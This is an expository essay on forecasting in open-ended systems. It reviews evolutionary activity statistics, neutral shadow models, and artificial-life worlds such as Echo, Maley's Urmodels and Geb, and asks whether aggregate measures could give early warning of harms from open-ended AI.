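# Predictable aggregate trends and unpredictable specific discoveries in open-ended systems

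## Aggregate measures, specific discoveries and what counts as a warning

An open-ended system keeps producing new and increasingly varied things without a fixed end goal. Biological evolution is the standard example. It has run for about four billion years, and *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of a trillion microbial species alone. Most scientists expect the novelty to continue because, as far as anyone knows, the same mechanisms are still at work.

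Researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to recreate lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry, have spent decades trying to build programs with the same property. One of the better-known attempts is POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. POET keeps a population of simulated agents, each with its own terrain to cross. The program makes small random changes to the terrains, trains the agents, and occasionally moves an agent from one terrain to another. Nobody gives it a list of terrains. After billions of training steps, it has agents that can cross terrains that agents trained directly on those terrains fail to cross.

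An observer can sometimes forecast how much an open-ended system will produce without knowing what it will produce. This matters for AI safety because a developer who cannot list the skills a system will acquire may still hope to monitor how fast it acquires them. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the developer is forecasting.

### An aggregate, a class, a specific discovery

An aggregate measure is one number that summarises a system's whole output, such as a count of new species or solved tasks. Researchers have built measures such as evolutionary activity, a running count of how long each component of a system has persisted, and ANNECS, a count of the new environments that a program has created and solved. A specific discovery is a particular trait, skill, strategy or invention. A class-level forecast falls between the two. It is a prediction that some discovery of a given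 kind will occur, without specifying which one or when.

Influenza illustrates all three. The number of new variants that laboratories will sequence next winter is an aggregate. The prediction that some strain will become resistant to an antiviral drug is a class-level forecast. Whether the strain behind the 1918 pandemic will ever cause another is a question about a specific outcome. *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit* (Day, 2011) uses this question to introduce a proof about the limits of evolutionary prediction.

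The smallest of the virus's eight genome segments has about 800 nucleotides, so it has 4^800 possible sequences, roughly 10^400 times the number of atoms in the universe. Day sets such practical obstacles aside and assumes the forecaster has a perfect model of how the viral population changes from one generation to the next. He assigns a whole number to every possible state of the population, which turns evolution into a sequence of numbers, and asks whether a theory could decide, for every state, whether the sequence will ever reach it. He proves that such a theory exists if and only if evolution is "progressive", meaning that some computable renumbering of the states makes the number rise at every step.

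In one half of the proof, if the states' numbers always rise as the model runs, the forecaster runs it until they pass the number of a given state. If that state has not appeared by then, it never will. Without such an ordering, running the model can confirm that the system reaches a state but cannot rule it out.

Day's theorem also applies to forecasts about a class of outcomes. Many genotypes may produce drug resistance, but asking whether any of them will appear is still asking whether evolution will enter a certain region of the space. Yet people predict drug resistance confidently and are usually right. Day's main explanation is that they predict by induction, because resistance has followed drug use so many times before, whereas his theorem restricts only what a forecaster can deduce from a model. (He also allows that evolution under drug pressure may be locally progressive.) If his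 main explanation is correct, a class-level forecast is as reliable as the record of earlier cases behind it, and no such record exists for a kind of harm that has never occurred.

### Novelty and learnability

Researchers have not agreed on what "open-ended" means. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams et al., 2024) collects definitions going back to 1995, some based on novelty and some on complexity, and finds no agreed quantitative measure. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) still describes the lack of a rigorous definition as an open problem. Among the formal definitions, the one in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind position paper, is the most directly relevant to forecasting because it is based on what an observer can and cannot predict.

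In their set-up a system produces a sequence of artifacts, $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. An artifact can be anything: a terrain, a Go strategy, a scientific paper. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ holds a statistical model $\hat{X}_t$ and uses it to predict a later artifact $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how bad that prediction turns out to be. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

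In words: freeze the observer's model at any moment, pick any later artifact, and somewhere beyond it lies another that the frozen model predicts worse. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that a longer history always improves the prediction of a given artifact. A system is open-ended, for that observer, if it is both novel and learnable.

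The novelty condition excludes a television showing uniform random noise, because the observer gradually learns the distribution and then nothing new remains. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, every switch brings novelty, but the system is not learnable because past channels are no guide to the next one. Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended because its mutations supply new terrains, while each mutation is small, so a terrain's ancestry is a good guide to its present features.

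Suppose the expected loss is $T-t$, the distance between the last artifact seen and the one to be predicted. Both conditions of the definition then hold. An observer who keeps up to date always predicts the next artifact with a loss of 1, while one who stopped after artifact 10 has a loss of 90 on artifact 100. The definition therefore allows fairly good short-range prediction, but it rules out a model that anyone can build once and rely on indefinitely, which is a problem for anyone who needs a long lead time.

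A random walk has exactly this loss. If a point moves one unit left or right at each tick on the toss of a coin, the expected squared error of the best prediction of its position equals the number of ticks ahead. The walk therefore passes both tests, though nobody would call it inventive. The definition captures a pattern of predictability and leaves the observer to judge whether the artifacts are interesting.

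Whether a system's output counts as novel also depends on who observes it and for how long. An oracle that already knew perfect play in Go, and scored strategies by how they fared against it, would never find a Go program's strategies novel. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned from 25 billion possible task variants in a simulated 3D world, began to run short of novelty after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off too, once its agents can solve every terrain that its encoding can describe. A forecaster who extrapolates such a system's output is also assuming that the system still has new things to find.

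### Why a summary can stay predictable

Both inequalities concern individual artifacts, and neither limits the error in forecasting how many artifacts will exist by a given date. In the random walk, for example, we can calculate before the first toss that the point's typical distance from the start (the root mean square) after 10,000 ticks will be 100 units, but we cannot predict which side of the start it will be on.

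Hughes and colleagues leave "interestingness" entirely to the observer's choice of loss. In their example, a research student reading another laboratory's papers ignores the font and attends to the methods. The only restriction is that the observer must fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. An observer whose loss measures only the number of papers per year could therefore find a laboratory predictable and uninteresting even while its work overturned the field.

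*Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution* (Corominas-Murtra, Seoane and Solé, 2016) makes the stronger claim that open-endedness itself produces a predictable aggregate. It describes a system's history as a string of symbols and measures its complexity by the length of the shortest program that could print the string. In an open-ended process the complexity per unit of time never falls, and in an unbounded one it eventually passes any limit. The paper adds a heredity principle, under which each step changes as little as the other conditions allow. It derives Zipf's law from a statistical version of these postulates: the most common component appears about twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on. The frequencies of words in *Moby Dick* and of folds in a protein database come close to this pattern. The paper concludes that a theory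 of such systems could predict "the statistical observables, but not the specific events".

The Zipf's law result supports the general point but is of limited use as a warning. Many processes generate Zipf's law, as the paper acknowledges, so finding it does not identify an open-ended system. The law also describes only how components are distributed in an inventory, not how fast the inventory grows or which components are dangerous.

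### Fifty new items a month

Suppose a system produces new items independently of one another at a steady average of 50 a month. Under those assumptions (a Poisson process), the variance of the monthly count equals its mean, so the typical error of a forecast of 50 is the square root of 50, or about 7. The count will fall between 43 and 57 in roughly seven months out of ten. The forecast for a year is 600, with a typical error of about 24, so the relative error falls from 14 per cent to 4 per cent. Forecasting over a longer period therefore reduces the error relative to the total, but the identity of each item remains unknown.

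The error of 7 assumes that discoveries are independent, which is often false in open-ended systems. One discovery can make a batch of others possible. If discoveries arrive in batches of ten, with an average of five batches a month, the mean is still 50 but the error rises to about 22.

A class-level forecast needs only the expected number of new items and the share of items that belong to the class. If 600 new items are expected in the coming year and one item in a hundred has proved harmful so far, the forecaster should expect six harmful items, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 400.

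The share of items that are harmful is harder to predict. Suppose that none of last year's 600 items did any harm. At 95 per cent confidence, that record is still consistent with a true share as high as 1 in 200, and at that share we should expect three harmful items next year. This bound also assumes that next year's items will resemble last year's, which the novelty condition gives us reason to doubt. A forecast of the total count may remain accurate when new kinds of items appear, but an estimate of how many are dangerous probably will not.

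Packard and colleagues point out that the count may miss new kinds of things, because researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of entities they have specified in advance. The count can also keep rising when nothing interesting happens. For example, they describe a very simple program by Arend Hintze that endlessly generates new entities that are all statistically much alike.

### What would make a measure a warning

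A warning here means information that arrives before a harm and is definite enough to change what someone does. The lead time is the interval between a measure's signal and the point when the harm could occur.

Writers on the safety of open-ended AI mostly stress how little anyone can foresee. Hughes and colleagues call such systems "increasingly unpredictable by design", and Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, judge them "intrinsically unpredictable". Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can control the systems' creativity predictably. The formal arguments for these claims concern particular artifacts, so a developer could still learn something from tracking an aggregate rate. How much the developer learns depends on three questions, which apply equally to fossils, bacteria, computer programs and the AI agents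 of 2026.

To serve as a warning, a measure must change before the harm occurs. In the steady-arrivals example it never changes, and the dangerous item arrives in a month of 50 like any other. A perfectly predictable aggregate may therefore be useless as an alarm, even if it is a good base rate. Day discusses a real quantity with this weakness, "free fitness", which is related to entropy and never decreases in certain models of evolution. Many different populations share the same value of free fitness, so any amount of biologically important change can occur while it stays constant. A count compiled at the end of the month also comes too late to warn of an item that arrived on the third.

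An observer can't infer the kind of harm from the total alone. A total of 57 instead of 50 is equally consistent with seven new games and seven new poisons. To learn more, the observer has to sort the items into classes, and then faces two problems again, because a class's share of the total is unstable and the class has to have been named beforehand.

Another test of a warning is whether anyone could act on it. A class-level forecast can be very useful even when it omits nearly every detail. A hospital that expects bacteria to become resistant to one antibiotic can hold a second in reserve without knowing which mutation will be responsible. A forecast that something unforeseen will go wrong within a year may be safer, but the hospital couldn't use it to decide what to stock. Hughes and colleagues advise decision-makers to prepare for unforeseen problems by being ready to adapt governance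 quickly and retrospectively. This is sensible, but the adaptation starts only after the artifact exists.

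## Evolutionary activity in the fossil record and in the Echo model

Evolutionary activity began as an attempt to find a variable that describes a whole living population, much as temperature describes a gas without tracking individual molecules. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, treated organisms as the molecules in this analogy. They thought that evolution might have overall statistical tendencies even though its details keep changing. They also recognized that the analogy is loose, because temperature usually describes a system at equilibrium and a biosphere never stops changing. They therefore averaged their quantities over short periods and followed those averages over long ones.

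Bedau and Packard simulated a population of "bugs" in a world of 128 by 128 sites, with lumps of food appearing at random places. Each bug carried 1,024 inherited rules, and each rule linked one pattern of nearby food to one move. Every rule had a counter that went up by one whenever the bug used the rule, and offspring inherited the count unless the rule mutated. Moving consumes food, so a rule that a lineage keeps using probably brings in more food than it consumes. Bedau and Packard ignored rules with fewer than about 75 uses and measured the share of rules passing that threshold at a given moment.

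To compare computer models with the history of life, Bedau, Packard and their co-workers measured how long each kind of organism lasted, because fossils record this but not how often an animal used a gene.

### Counting ages

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, call the unit that they count a component. In their computer model it is a genotype, the complete set of inherited instructions that an organism carries. In the fossil record it is a taxonomic family, a group of related species such as the cats. Each component $i$ has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists:

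$$a_i(t)=\sum_{k\le t}\delta_i(k),\qquad \delta_i(k)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \text{ exists at time } k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The activity $a_i(t)$ of a component that has existed without a break is its age. Useful innovations tend to last, so age is a rough sign of usefulness.

Four statistics follow, all of them computed over the components alive at time $t$. Diversity $D(t)$ is the number of components. Total activity is the sum of their ages, and mean activity is the total divided by diversity:

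$$A_{\text{cum}}(t)=\sum_i a_i(t),\qquad \bar{A}_{\text{cum}}(t)=\frac{A_{\text{cum}}(t)}{D(t)}.$$

New activity adds up only the ages that fall inside a window from $a_0$ to $a_1$, and again divides by diversity:

$$A_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{i:\ a_0\le a_i(t)\le a_1} a_i(t).$$

The window includes only components that have lasted just long enough to count as adaptive, so new activity should measure how fast successful innovations enter the system.

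Suppose that at step 5 component A has existed for five steps, B for three and C for one. Then $D=3$, total activity is $5+3+1=9$, and mean activity is 3. With a window from 2 to 4, only B counts towards new activity, which is $3/3=1$. If all three survive to step 6 and nothing new appears, their ages become 6, 4 and 2. Total activity rises to 12, mean activity to 4 and new activity to $(4+2)/3=2$. New activity doubles although nothing new arrived, because B is one step older and C, which appeared at step 5, has now entered the window.

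If the three components survive and no others join them, mean activity keeps rising by one at every step, while new activity falls to zero at step 9, when C leaves the window. *Quantifying the Extent and Intensity of Adaptive Evolution* (Bedau, 1999) therefore uses total and mean activity to measure how much adaptive structure a system contains and new activity to measure how fast the system is creating more, and a rise in one of these quantities is only weak evidence about the other.

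### The neutral shadow

Some components last because they are useful and others because they are lucky. To estimate how much luck contributes, Bedau and colleagues run a copy of the system in which selection is random. They call this copy a neutral shadow, and they developed the 1998 version for Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland.

Each agent in Echo has a "chromosome" of eleven strings of letters, and the letters stand for the resources in its world. When two agents meet, a comparison of their strings determines whether they fight, trade or mate. An agent that has gathered enough letters to copy its chromosome reproduces, sometimes with mutations. Holland gave Echo no formula for fitness. How well an agent does depends on which other agents are around, which is why Bedau and colleagues thought Echo especially promising as a model of complex adaptation.

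The shadow of an Echo run contains creatures that have no location or food and do not interact with one another. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, the shadow program picks one of its own creatures at random to be a parent. The child inherits the parent's genotype, which is only a label, unless a mutation gives it a new one, and mutations occur at the same rate as in Echo. Whenever an agent dies in Echo, the program kills a shadow creature at random. Births and deaths therefore happen at the same times in both populations, but in the shadow, chance alone determines which genotypes persist.

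For mean activity, the correction is a subtraction of the shadow's value from Echo's. If the remainder is negligible or negative, Echo gets no credit for adaptation. For new activity, the shadow sets the window. The procedure pools the activity values from the whole run, for Echo and for the shadow, and plots how often each value occurs. Low values are more common in the shadow and high values more common in Echo, so the two curves cross. At the crossing point $a'$ a given value is equally likely to have come from either population. The window is then

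$$a_0,\,a_1 = a' \mp 0.05\,(a_{\max}-a'),$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the highest activity that occurs in either. In one Echo run of five million time steps, $a'$ was 210,000 steps and the window ran from 170,000 to 250,000.

A shadow fits only the run it copies, which makes it awkward to compare systems. In *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, Rechtsteiner and Bedau replaced it with a general-purpose version that has only five parameters: the population size, the reproduction rate, the number of genes, the number of variants of each gene and the mutation rate. On a simple relative of the 1992 bug world, its diversity was indistinguishable from that of the custom-made shadow. They report the surplus activity as a ratio to the neutral level, so activity at ten times the neutral level gives an excess of 9.

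### Three classes of long-term behaviour

Bedau and colleagues sort long-term evolution into three classes according to the corrected statistics.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | All shadows of Echo; Echo at extreme mutation rates, or with very little interaction and a very low tax |
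| 2. Bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction and a moderate tax |
| 3. Unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | Fossil families since the Cambrian |

Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so it grows without limit in class 3 because diversity does. Other combinations are logically possible, but the 1998 paper reports that every system observed for long enough, with its data properly corrected, fell into one of these three classes.

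The definition of "unbounded" is stricter than the everyday word. A statistic $f$ is unbounded if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\sup f(t)}{t}>0,$$

which means that its highest value so far must keep growing at least in proportion to time. If diversity grew as the square root of time, it would pass every limit eventually and still count as bounded. The definition also concerns an infinite future, and every record is finite. To put a system in class 3 is therefore to assume that its observed trend will continue.

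### Evita, Bugs, Echo and the fossils

The comparison with the fossil record started a year earlier with two simpler models. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) used Evita, in which small self-copying programs compete for room on a grid, and a version of Bugs in which food lies in three-by-three blocks of sites. Evita's programs interact only by reproducing into a neighbour's place, so they can gain an advantage only by reproducing faster. The bugs gain an advantage by cycling through more of the nine sites in a block, because a longer cycle feeds a larger population.

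Improvement soon stopped in both models. In Evita, most of the gains in speed came at the beginning, and the population then drifted among equally good genotypes. In Bugs, at least three major innovations appeared in the first fifth of a million-step run, followed by drift. Neither model showed a long-term trend in any of the statistics. Activity in both was still far higher than in their neutral versions, which is good evidence that the counters detect adaptation when it occurs.

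For the history of life, both papers used two catalogues that list the geological stages in which families first and last appear. Michael Benton's covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms, and Jack Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. Bedau and colleagues converted the stages into millions of years, so a family that appeared 100 million years ago and is still alive has an activity of 100. They started at the Cambrian explosion, about 570 million years ago on their time scale, because earlier fossils are too scarce. (They would have preferred to count species, but the data on families are much more complete.)

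Diversity and total activity in the fossil record both rise faster than linearly. Mean activity rises at a roughly steady rate into the Permian period, which ended about 250 million years ago, and then shows no trend. The growth in total activity since then therefore comes mainly from the growing number of families. The 1998 paper added a measure of new activity, found it positive throughout, and placed the biosphere in class 3.

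Echo was the harder comparison because its agents interact in ways that Evita's programs and the bugs cannot. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the probability of interaction and a "metabolic tax" on the agents' resources across their full workable ranges. With almost no mutation, only one genotype existed at a time. It aged by one unit per step in both Echo and the shadow, so subtracting the shadow's activity from Echo's left nothing. When nearly every child was a mutant, no genotype had time to benefit from being well adapted. Between these extremes, when agents interacted often and the tax was moderate, mean and new activity were well above the shadow's. But diversity always stayed bounded, and Echo never reached class 3.

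In 1997 Bedau and colleagues argued that a gap of this kind arises because organisms in the biosphere keep creating niches for other organisms, whereas the models have a fixed supply of opportunities. They doubted that larger or more complicated versions of the same models would behave differently. The Echo results support part of this view, because fighting, trading and mating were not enough to produce unbounded activity. But none of these experiments added new niches, so they don't show that the lack of new niches explains the gap.

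### What the fossil verdict assumes

Activity in Echo counted as adaptive only if it exceeded the activity in a neutral shadow model, but the fossil record has no such shadow. Bedau and colleagues argue that the record is already filtered for adaptation, because a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving a trace. They therefore treat any appearance in the record as evidence of adaptation, and they place the window for new activity at the very bottom of the age range.

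A family that left fossils was presumably adequate at surviving, but it is less clear whether it was an adaptive innovation. In Evita, new genotypes kept spreading and producing peaks in total and mean activity long after improvement had stopped. They were excellent at reproducing, but no better than the genotypes they displaced. Fossil families could have replaced one another in the same way.

The assumption matters because only diversity separates class 3 from class 2, and selection lowers diversity in the models. The neutral versions of Evita and Bugs were more diverse than the originals, and Echo's shadow was more diverse than Echo in the runs with the most adaptation. At one mutation rate, Rechtsteiner and Bedau found about a quarter as many genotypes with selection as without it. An increase in diversity is therefore not, by itself, evidence of adaptation.

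A shadow built from the family catalogues also would not show whether the growth in diversity is adaptive. It would copy the date of every origination and extinction but choose at random which families go extinct. The number of families at each date would then be exactly the same as in the real record, and only their ages would differ. A test would need a shadow at a lower level, such as species or individual organisms, for which the data are much poorer.

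Both papers also mention a sampling bias, the "pull of the present". Palaeontologists have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, which would make the number of families appear to grow even if it had been constant. Both papers leave measuring this effect to future work.

### Choices that change the result

A system's class depends on how it is described, as Bedau and colleagues acknowledge. They note that one system could fall into different classes at the genetic level and at the level of bodily traits. The fossil record could also fall into different classes, depending on what is counted. According to Bedau and Packard, nearly all the major groups of invertebrates with hard parts originated in the Cambrian explosion. If so, a count of major groups instead of families would have risen early and barely changed since, and the same history would no longer look unbounded.

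A poor choice of component can hide evolution or falsely indicate it. Bedau and Packard give the example of useful new combinations of existing genes, which spread through a population without changing the frequency of any single gene, so counters attached to single genes would miss them. If counters were attached to stretches of DNA with no function, they would register evolution when nothing useful was changing.

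Researchers also have to decide what makes a counter go up. The 1992 paper counted uses, and the later ones counted time steps. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, which applies the statistics to a simulated ecosystem, uses each species' population instead. A rare species that survives for a long time scores high by age but low by population.

The window is the easiest choice to vary. In the worked example, a window from 2 to 4 gives a new activity of 1. Lowering the bottom edge to 1 adds C and gives 4/3, while a window from 4 to 5 includes only A and gives 5/3. Bedau and Packard chose their threshold by looking at the plot and report that the exact value makes little difference as long as it is high enough. The crossing-point rule of 1998 is less subjective, but its 5 per cent figure is still a convention.

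### Same dates, same statistics

Every formula above depends only on when each component was present, not on what it is or does. If a family of predators in Sepkoski's catalogue were replaced by a family of filter feeders that appeared and vanished in the same stages, diversity, total activity, mean activity and new activity would not change. The same is true if any number of families are replaced, as long as the dates stay the same.

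The neutral correction doesn't help with this, because it removes the effect of chance but doesn't sort the contents. High activity also doesn't mean that organisms have become better at anything. Rechtsteiner and Bedau warn that excess activity has no particular correlation with fitness, and that a rise means only that more of the components' persistence is due to their adaptive value. "Adaptive" here means good for the component, and a parasite and its host that have lasted equally long contribute equally.

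Bedau considers it a strength that the statistics require no understanding of the problem an evolving program is working on. A researcher can therefore run them automatically over thousands of settings and compare very different systems. This is useful for checking whether a system is still producing innovations, but determining whether any of them are dangerous requires other evidence.

The records behind the statistics could provide part of the answer. The counters belong to individual components, so a researcher who sees new activity jump can look up which genotype has just entered the window and study it. The jump shows where to look, and studying the genotype provides the warning. The counters still miss any new kind of component, but the 1998 paper partly answers this "emergence problem" by arguing that a major innovation at one level usually disturbs the levels around it. A count of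 cell types, for example, would have jumped when multicellular life appeared. That jump would have shown that something had happened, but not that it was the origin of animals and plants.

### The delay before a component counts

A component has to survive for some time before it counts as adaptive. In the worked example, C exists at step 5 but adds nothing to new activity until step 6. In the Echo run with a window from 170,000 to 250,000, a genotype had to last for 170,000 time steps, or 3.4 per cent of the run, before it registered. Any effect it had on other agents during that time would have come before the signal.

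The delay can be longer than the window suggests. The crossing point depends on ages pooled over the entire run, so nobody can calculate it until the run ends. Someone watching a live system would have to use a threshold from earlier runs and assume that it still applied.

A lower threshold would give an earlier signal but also more false ones. Most new genotypes are useless and soon disappear, and Bedau and Packard set their threshold high so that these would be gone before reaching it. Below the crossing point, a given age is more typical of the shadow than of Echo, so an observer who acts on genotypes that young will react mostly to chance.

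How much the delay matters depends on the harm. A component that does damage only by spreading slowly for a long time may enter the window while there is still time to act, but if a component can do damage as soon as it exists, the damage may already be done by the time it is counted in new activity.

For fossils the threshold is almost zero, because every family counts as adaptive from its first appearance, but the catalogues are too coarse to make use of such a low threshold. Both papers quote Sepkoski and a co-author, who judged that family data can reveal trends lasting from about five million to tens of millions of years.

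### Trends without a tested forecast

Bedau and colleagues claimed in 1997 that the biosphere has "arrows" of increasing total activity and increasing diversity, and that these give biological evolution a direction that the models lack. The 1998 paper restated this claim by placing the biosphere in class 3. Both papers describe the whole fossil record, but neither uses the trends to forecast anything or fits a curve to the earlier periods to test how well it predicts the later ones.

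The 1997 paper contains a reason for caution about such a forecast. The fossil curve for total activity looks much like the early part of the curve for Bugs, before the bugs ran out of improvements. Someone who extrapolated from the first 200,000 steps of that run would have predicted growth that did not happen. The authors accept that the biosphere too may have been in a temporary phase throughout the fossil record.

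If the trend is real, someone who counted families through the Cretaceous period and projected the count forward would have correctly forecast more families in the long run. The forecast would have given no hint of the extinction that ended the period and killed the last dinosaurs, probably after a meteorite impact. The curves clearly show that extinction, and the larger one at the end of the Permian, but only as a fall in the number of families, so they give no warning before the losses begin.

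In 1997 the authors conjectured that their conclusion about Evita and Bugs would also hold for Echo, and in 1998 they found that it did. This class-level forecast, based on experience with similar systems, is the closest this work comes to a tested prediction. Rechtsteiner and Bedau later found that activity in their models follows a power law in the mutation rate, which might let someone estimate the activity at an untried rate. Such an estimate would predict the effect of changing a setting, but not what the system will do next.

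In 1998, Bedau and colleagues also suspected that no artificial system yet belonged to class 3, and they made building one a priority for their field. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley responded with toy models that met the definition, but called their success "underwhelming". A simulated world named Geb later also passed the test.

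## Artificial worlds that pass the test for unbounded evolution

### Maley's four toy models

In 1999, Maley built four very simple models, which he called Urmodels 1 to 4. They suggest that systems that aren't inventive can also produce a rising activity curve, so such a curve may not be good evidence of invention.

Every world has a limit on diversity (the Earth can't hold more species than it has molecules), so he first relaxed the requirement so that diversity only has to keep growing until the system approaches its limit. His models run on a grid of 256 by 256 niches, and each niche holds at most one species, represented by a string of 32 bits. A run starts with one species in the middle and stops before the grid fills up.

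In Urmodel 1, species spread into empty neighbouring niches, flipping one bit each time. Diversity grows, but the ages of the species match those in the neutral shadow because no species has an advantage. Urmodel 2 adds competition, and the species that differs most from its competitors wins. Diversity and mean activity grow, but new activity slowly falls towards zero.

In Urmodel 3, hosts fill the grid, each a fixed 32-bit pattern, and parasites spread across them. A parasite's fitness is the number of its bits that match the host's. It can displace a neighbouring parasite if it would be at least as fit there, and it has a one in ten chance of invading a host that has never had a parasite. The first parasite matches none of its host's bits. Diversity, mean activity and new activity all rise. In Urmodel 4, the hosts evolve too, and they gain fitness by not matching their parasites. Diversity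 still rises and new activity stays positive, but mean activity levels off because hosts and parasites keep making each other's adaptations obsolete.

Maley counted Urmodels 3 and 4 as cases of unbounded evolutionary activity, but thought nobody would be satisfied with Urmodel 3 as an example of open-ended evolution. He had supplied its niches instead of letting the species create them, and he wrote that its products "would never surprise us". An observer can read a host's 32 bits before the run begins and know that the best possible parasite is an exact copy of them, yet the activity curve still rises.

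Urmodel 4 has the opposite problem. Its species adapt constantly, yet their mean activity is lower than the shadow's because better species soon replace successful ones. Maley suggested counting components that are young and common, since these must have spread faster than chance would allow. This would also give an earlier signal than a count based on age.

### Geb

In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that his simulated world, Geb, had reached class 3. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes Geb in full. The world is a 20-by-20 grid of squares, and the grid's opposite edges join. Each square has room for one agent, so the population never exceeds 400. An agent can turn left or right, move forward, kill the agent in front of it or try to reproduce with it. Each agent's neural network controls these actions and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents.

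In Geb, an agent's genotype is a string of bits that encodes rules for growing its network. When two agents reproduce, the program joins the start of one string to the end of the other and flips one bit. It cuts the second string one position before or after the cut in the first, so the child's string is one bit longer or shorter than the second parent's. The child takes the square beyond the mate if that square is empty, and otherwise replaces the mate. Geb has no fitness formula, so an agent's success depends entirely on how it and the other agents interact.

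Channon used as components the growth rules that agents actually use, rather than whole genotypes, because much of a genotype has no effect on the agent. He left out the part of each rule that most often mutates without consequence. A network can have at most 20 nodes, so a population of 400 can use only a limited number of rules, and diversity cannot grow forever. Geb could therefore reach class 3 only through unbounded mean activity, a possibility that Bedau and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote and that Channon labelled class 3b.

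Channon ran Geb 20 times. A typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. Mean and total activity rose much faster than in the shadow, new activity stayed positive, and diversity levelled off, which put Geb in class 3b. The crossing-point rule for setting the new-activity window gave an age of about 142,000 steps, but components of that age were common in the shadow by the end of the run, so Channon used a window from 280,000 to 320,000 steps instead.

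### Which system passed first

Channon calls Geb the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test, where "autonomous" means that it runs without continual human intervention, unlike the global economy. He rejects Maley's earlier, similar claim for Urmodel 3. He objects that Urmodel 3 had less new activity than its shadow, that Urmodel 4 had lower mean activity than its shadow, and that Maley examined both only during their initial growth.

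Maley and Channon disagreed about what would have happened if the Urmodel 3 runs had continued. When the runs stopped, the model's new activity was rising and its shadow's was falling. Maley saw no reason to think the two curves would not cross, while Channon saw no reason to think they would. Urmodel 4 is an easier case because its mean activity was below its shadow's, which the 1998 procedure does not count.

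Maley's models therefore pass under his own relaxed requirement, though Urmodel 3 does so only with some extrapolation. Geb was the first to pass under a stricter reading, which requires activity to exceed the shadow's during the run and keep rising well after the start. The stricter reading is more useful. Maley thought that many artificial-life models would probably pass as Urmodel 3 does if researchers looked only at their growth phase.

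### A shadow that keeps up

After Geb passed the test, Channon looked for faults in it. His main concern was that after millions of steps of random selection, the shadow's population has little in common with Geb's, so it no longer shows what chance would do to Geb.

Channon also distrusted mean activity. In a system of 50 components, a single component that never disappears raises the mean by 1/50 of a step at every step, without limit, even if the other 49 are constantly replaced. He preferred the median, but with the old shadow the median rose in both populations, and the difference between them was inconclusive.

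His solution was to reset the shadow. Every 1,000 steps the program records which components exist and then makes the shadow an exact copy of Geb's current population. The shadow runs with random selection until the next record. Each component still present in Geb then has the score

$$a_i^N(t)=\sum_{k\le t}\left[\delta_i^R(k)-\delta_i^S(k)\right],$$

where $\delta_i^R(k)$ is 1 if component $i$ exists in Geb at record $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\delta_i^S(k)$ is the same for the shadow. A component gains a point when it survives in Geb but not in the shadow, and loses one in the opposite case. If it appears in 100 consecutive records of Geb and the shadow loses it in 40 of them, it scores 40 instead of 100.

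A component with no effect on survival is as likely to lose points as to gain them, so the lowest score in a run indicates how far chance can move a score in either direction. In 20 new runs no score fell as low as −30, so Channon treated a score of 30 as evidence of adaptation. He counted a component as new only when it first reached that score. Geb still reached class 3b in a typical run, and this time the median clearly rose as well.

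Anyone who expected every run to follow the typical curve would have been wrong in 8 of the 40 runs. Three of the new runs effectively ended in extinction, and two stagnated when the only surviving species stopped reproducing. Three of the original 20 also failed, two through near-extinction and one because a mutation left the only species turning and killing without reproducing. Channon blames the small population, and he has some evidence for this. When he introduced a few agents from other runs, they quickly displaced the species that had stopped reproducing.

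Stout and Spector (2005), in *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics*, then tried to find flaws in the test by applying it, with Channon's changes, to systems that seemed intuitively unlifelike. They found no class 3 behaviour in these systems, but did not conclude that the test had no shortcomings.

Stout and Spector's explanation, which Channon quotes, is that simple fitness functions seem to force a trade-off between innovation and persistence. If the conditions for success stay fixed, a population can keep its good components but eventually runs out of improvements, whereas if they keep changing, new components keep succeeding but the old ones lose their value. To get both, new adaptations must always be needed while earlier ones remain useful, and Stout and Spector doubted that any simple fitness function could achieve this. Their experiments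 suggest that a trivial system can't easily pass the corrected test, which makes Geb's result more impressive, but they don't show what a system that passes has invented.

### What Channon saw in Geb

Channon watched the agents and studied diagrams of their networks. Crude strategies, such as always moving forward and killing, prevailed for the first ten or twenty thousand steps. In every run, the first species to dominate after that turned in tight circles while trying to kill and reproduce at the same time. Signals from each agent's network kept its neighbours turning. The agents mated with others just before killing them, and the offspring usually appeared on the far side of the victim, out of the killer's path.

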